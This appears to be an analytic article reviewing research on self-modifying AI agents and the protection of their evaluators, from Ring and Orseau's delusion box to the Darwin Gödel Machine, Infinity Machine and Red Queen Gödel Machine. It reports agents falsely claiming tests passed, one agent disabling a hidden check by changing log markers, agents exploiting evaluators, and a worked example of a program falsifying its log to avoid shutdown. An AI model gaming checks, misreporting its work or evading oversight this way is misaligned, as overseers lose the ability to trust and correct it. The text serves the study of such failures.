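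Each of these calls for a different protection. Making the script read-only prevents edits to it, but the log is reliable only if a separate program writes it. A further test that plays no part in the selection helps protect against selection. Evidence that a system has no wish to deceive anyone doesn't help, because selection can happen without such a wish.

After Thompson altered the compiler, reading the login program's clean source code no longer showed what the program did. A language model that controlled its own activations could similarly make an activation readout misleading, though the models that had to repeat one sentence for 50 turns showed only small effects. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. Tests can also do harm. Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that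 poisoned benchmarks can leave lasting changes in self-modifying coding agents.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agents would falsify their own observations if they could. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and a program for the box. The box runs this program on each observation from the world and passes the result to the agent. At first it passes everything on unchanged.

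They considered four agents:

- A reinforcement learner maximises its reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives with each observation. It programs the box to replace the reward with 1.
- A goal-seeker tries to obtain observations that count as success. It programs the box to produce them.
- A predictor earns a point for each observation it predicts correctly. It makes the box output a sequence that is easy to predict.
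- A knowledge-seeker tries to learn as much as possible about its environment. It avoids constant use of the box, because output that it has programmed itself contains no news about the world.

The reinforcement learner, the goal-seeker and the predictor all have goals that concern their observations, and the box lets them achieve these goals without affecting the world. Ring and Orseau argue for these claims but do not prove them rigorously.

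An agent may be unsure whether there is a box. Let P be the probability that there is one, and r the reward that the reinforcement learner expects if a box exists and it doesn't use it. Trying the box is worth at least P, since the reward is 1 if the box exists. Not trying it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that a world without a box pays the full reward. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

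P > 1 / (2 − r).

This happens once P is above two thirds if r is 0.5, or above 91% if r is 0.9, so an agent that is doing badly needs less certainty.

Requiring proofs does not help. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would also use the box. Its target theorem is about expected reward, which the box does raise, so the theorem and its proof are both correct.

"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers a world that can overwrite an agent's code. The agent has a "delusion box" that lets it alter its own observations, including its reward signal. Under certain conditions, the ideal reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. The box already gives it the highest reward at every step, so a change to its code can only reduce that reward.

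One reply is to give the agent a goal about the world itself. In Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal, the agent builds a model of its environment and calculates its utility from that model. Programming the box then gains it nothing, as long as the model shows that the world behind the box is unchanged. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends this approach and concedes that it needs an accurate model. The paper points out, however, that agents with inaccurate models would have simpler and more serious failures anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. But the agent may also be able to edit the utility formula, since it is part of the agent's code.

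### Judging the future by present or future goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess program that submits its moves as text. A bug also lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function, the formula it uses to score outcomes, with one that always returns 1.

Suppose that the program has ten games left and that its present utility function gives 1 for each win. It can play on, in which case it expects to win six games. Or it can make the edit, after which every game will score 1 whatever happens, so it will stop trying and lose all ten. The value of each action depends on how the program judges the future:

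| How the program judges the future | Play on | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| By its present utility function, expecting to stop trying after the edit | 6 | 0 |
| By the utility function it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| By its present utility function, expecting to play as before | 6 | 6 |

A program that judges by its future utility function makes the edit, because the new function will give it the maximum score. A program that ignores how the edit would change its own behaviour is indifferent to it, so any small convenience could lead it to make the edit and then lose every game.

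Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its present utility function. They prove that every optimal strategy for such an agent leaves its behaviour essentially unmodified, even if the agent can make any modification at any time. Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal strategy does this.

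The proof assumes that the environment does not react to changes in the agent. In practice, operators might switch off programs with one utility function and leave those with another running. An agent might then do better, even by its current utility function, if it changed that function.

"Harmless" here also means harmless to the agent's present goal, and that goal may give the agent a reason to tamper with other people's tools. Suppose a person will read the chess program's log after the first game, with a 50% chance of stopping the program because of what the log shows. Leaving the log alone is worth 0.6 + 0.5 × 5.4 = 3.3 wins on average, while falsifying it is worth 6. The program in the first row of the table would falsify the log for the same reason it leaves its utility function alone.

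### The agent that removed the markers

In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw a system with no explicit utility function defeat a check. When its input became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one example, it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had run none.

To reduce these false claims, the researchers let the system edit the agent for 150 rounds and scored each version on three programming tasks. The agent's code wrote special markers in the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. A version could earn one point for producing no imitations, and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model.

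Agent 96 scored 1.67 honestly, after its ancestors had improved the logging and removed invented tool calls from the output. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits. The second edit replaced the markers with a different format, so the check could no longer find them. The agent's instructions prohibited changing the markers, and the researchers had hidden the checking code from it. A comment in the new code describes the edit only as using a structured format instead of text markers.

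The researchers do not explain what first drew their attention to agent 114. But the system records every edit, and the record of this agent's edit shows the markers disappearing. The researchers concluded that the agent had not solved the problem.

This single case shows that this kind of system can reach a perfect score by disabling a check whose code it cannot see. It does not show how often this happens, although Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that cheating was more frequent when they did not hide the checking code. It also does not show whether the model was trying to defeat the check or only tidying up the log, since selection would have rewarded either.

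Protecting the checking code didn't help, because the code that wrote the markers was part of the agent, and the agent could edit it. If separate software had written the markers, this edit would not have affected the check. Testing the check on a known failure would also have exposed the fault. For example, if someone had added a fake tool call to a log from agent 114, the check would have found nothing wrong.

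### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can propose changes to its own prompts, tools and working methods but cannot access anything that produces its score. A fixed core holds the evaluators, the hidden test data and the budget. The core runs every solution itself and does not rely on the agent's account. It accepts a change to the agent only if the scores on two sets of tasks do not fall by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times as high. A person must first review any change that produces a gain of more than 0.3.

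The agents still found weaknesses in the evaluators four times, usually within one round. One task was to add ten-digit numbers using a neural network with as few adjustable parameters as possible. Within two and a half minutes, an agent had written four of its five parameters into the program as constants and claimed to have only one. Another task was to find planets from dips in the brightness of stars. Its evaluator did not limit the credit for dips that occurred only once, so an agent submitted 240 of them.

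In both cases, the agents had described the trick in their own reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. Ganesan admits that two evaluators remained exploitable for a full round before they were repaired. Ganesan observed no attempts to read hidden data or escape from the sandbox, but did not search the logs systematically for them.

The system can also run without a person. One agent then writes the evaluator, the core tries it on cases with known answers, a second agent tries to get invalid solutions accepted, and a third checks the final result without seeing the evaluator. In one of three such runs, the evaluator gave worse solutions higher scores. None of the checks caught the mistake because they tested whether the evaluator accepted the right solutions, not whether it scored better solutions higher.

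The main drawback of this design is that it relies on human work. Agents cannot edit the evaluators, but they can exploit errors in them until a person fixes those errors. Ganesan also made the most important improvements to the system by hand. The core tested only one change that the system had written for itself, and rejected it because it doubled the cost for a gain of 0.017 on one set of tasks. All the reported discoveries therefore came from the original version, and there is no evidence yet that the design can improve itself.

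### Evaluators that change against a fixed standard

A fixed evaluator may become too easy for agents as they improve, and some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no automatic test. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, therefore let evaluators evolve together with the agents they score. The search runs in periods:

1. During a period, one frozen evaluator scores all the agents.
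2. Meanwhile, the system creates rival evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers have accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the period, the best rival replaces the current evaluator if it does better on the anchor.
4. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from two evaluators are not comparable.

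The anchor limits how much worse an evaluator can become. If every measured score is within η of the evaluator's true score on the anchor, a replacement can be at most 2η worse than its predecessor. For example, if measured scores can be off by up to 3 percentage points, a replacement could be up to 6 points worse.

On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the best agent from this search passed 82.1% of new tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. In paper writing, the average acceptance rate from four AI reviewers rose from 21.8% to 40.5%.

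The method needs extra computation because the system must rescore old agents after each replacement. If each period ends after twice as many evaluations as the last, rescoring adds at most twice the original number of evaluations. Finding the best paper writer took about five times as many tokens as finding the fixed-evaluator one, although another version achieved 38.8% with nearly the same number of tokens as the baseline. There is also no way to identify the best writer of the whole search, because a different reviewer scores each period's writers and the writers have no anchor of their own.

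A more serious problem is that an evaluator can do well on the anchor and badly elsewhere. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search was more accurate on the labelled papers than the one Iacob and colleagues preferred, but it accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. To correct this, they collected AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates and judged 80% of the labelled papers correctly.

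But no human reviewer read the AI-written papers, so nobody knows how many deserved to be accepted or whether the papers got better. The rise to 40.5% shows only that the writers became better at satisfying AI reviewers, one of which came from the same search.

The agents and their evaluators may also share weaknesses. On the two coding benchmarks, 83% and 90% of the accepted edits changed code that the programming agent shared with its reviewer. Iacob and colleagues count this sharing as an advantage, since one edit can improve both. However, it also makes the reviewer more likely to miss the agent's mistakes, as happened with proof checkers that shared code. Automatic tests can still catch some of these mistakes in programming, but paper writing has no such tests.

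### Would it still be the same system?

Both of these designs keep a standard that the agents cannot change. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) considers systems without this restriction. It argues that a system that edits its own evaluators and its model of itself undermines the standards for judging whether it is still the same system. If so, it would be unclear whether approval of one version still applied to the next.

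Perrier represents the system by three operations on its state: an update U, the tests D that the system uses to tell its features apart, and a self-description R, which it builds from those tests. U and D commute, meaning that their order makes no difference, if [U, D] = UD − DU is zero. If an update changes the tests, U and D do not commute. Perrier proves that [U, R] is then a sum of terms that each contain [U, D]. Unless these terms cancel, U and R do not commute either, so updating the system before describing it gives a different result from updating it afterwards.

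Perrier says a system has "unconditional identity" if U, D and R all preserve some non-trivial property that we can treat as making it the same system. Perrier concludes that systems that alter their own tests have no such property and remain the same only relative to a standard that someone chooses to hold fixed.

The algebra is correct, but this conclusion does not follow from it. Suppose a system's state consists of a serial number, 7 or 8, and a test version, a or b. The update U switches the version and leaves the serial number alone. The test D keeps any state with version a and turns any state with version b into zero, and R is the same as D. Starting from version a, testing and then updating gives version b, while updating and then testing gives zero, so U and D do not commute. But none of the three operations turns a 7 into an 8 or an 8 into a 7, so they all preserve the property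 "has serial number 7". Perrier acknowledges at one point that the algebra does not rule out properties like this.

A defender could answer that a system with unlimited powers could change its serial number too, but such a system would not necessarily do so. The agents that Everitt and colleagues studied can replace their utility function at any time, but those that meet the two conditions have no reason to.

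The order of describing and updating matters in ordinary cases too. If a man describes himself and then shaves off his beard, his description is out of date, though the same man could have described himself accurately by shaving first.

Perrier calls such a system the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") on a larger scale. But in Perrier's account, the liar paradox arises when two operations commute, while the theorem is about operations that do not. Perrier also lists the Darwin Gödel Machine both among the systems with a fixed benchmark and among those that alter their own tests. Its agents could not edit the benchmark, although agent 114 did change what one check read. The argument covers only systems whose self-model is built from tests, which may exclude many neural networks.

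A weaker claim holds despite these objections. When an update replaces a test, people can compare results from before and after the update only by a standard that the update did not change. Iacob and colleagues erase the old scores for this reason. Perrier notes that for ordinary software, source control and other outside records supply the standard. The archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine is a record of this kind. Anyone who has the old code and the old tests can run those tests on a new version, regardless of how it scores on its own tests.
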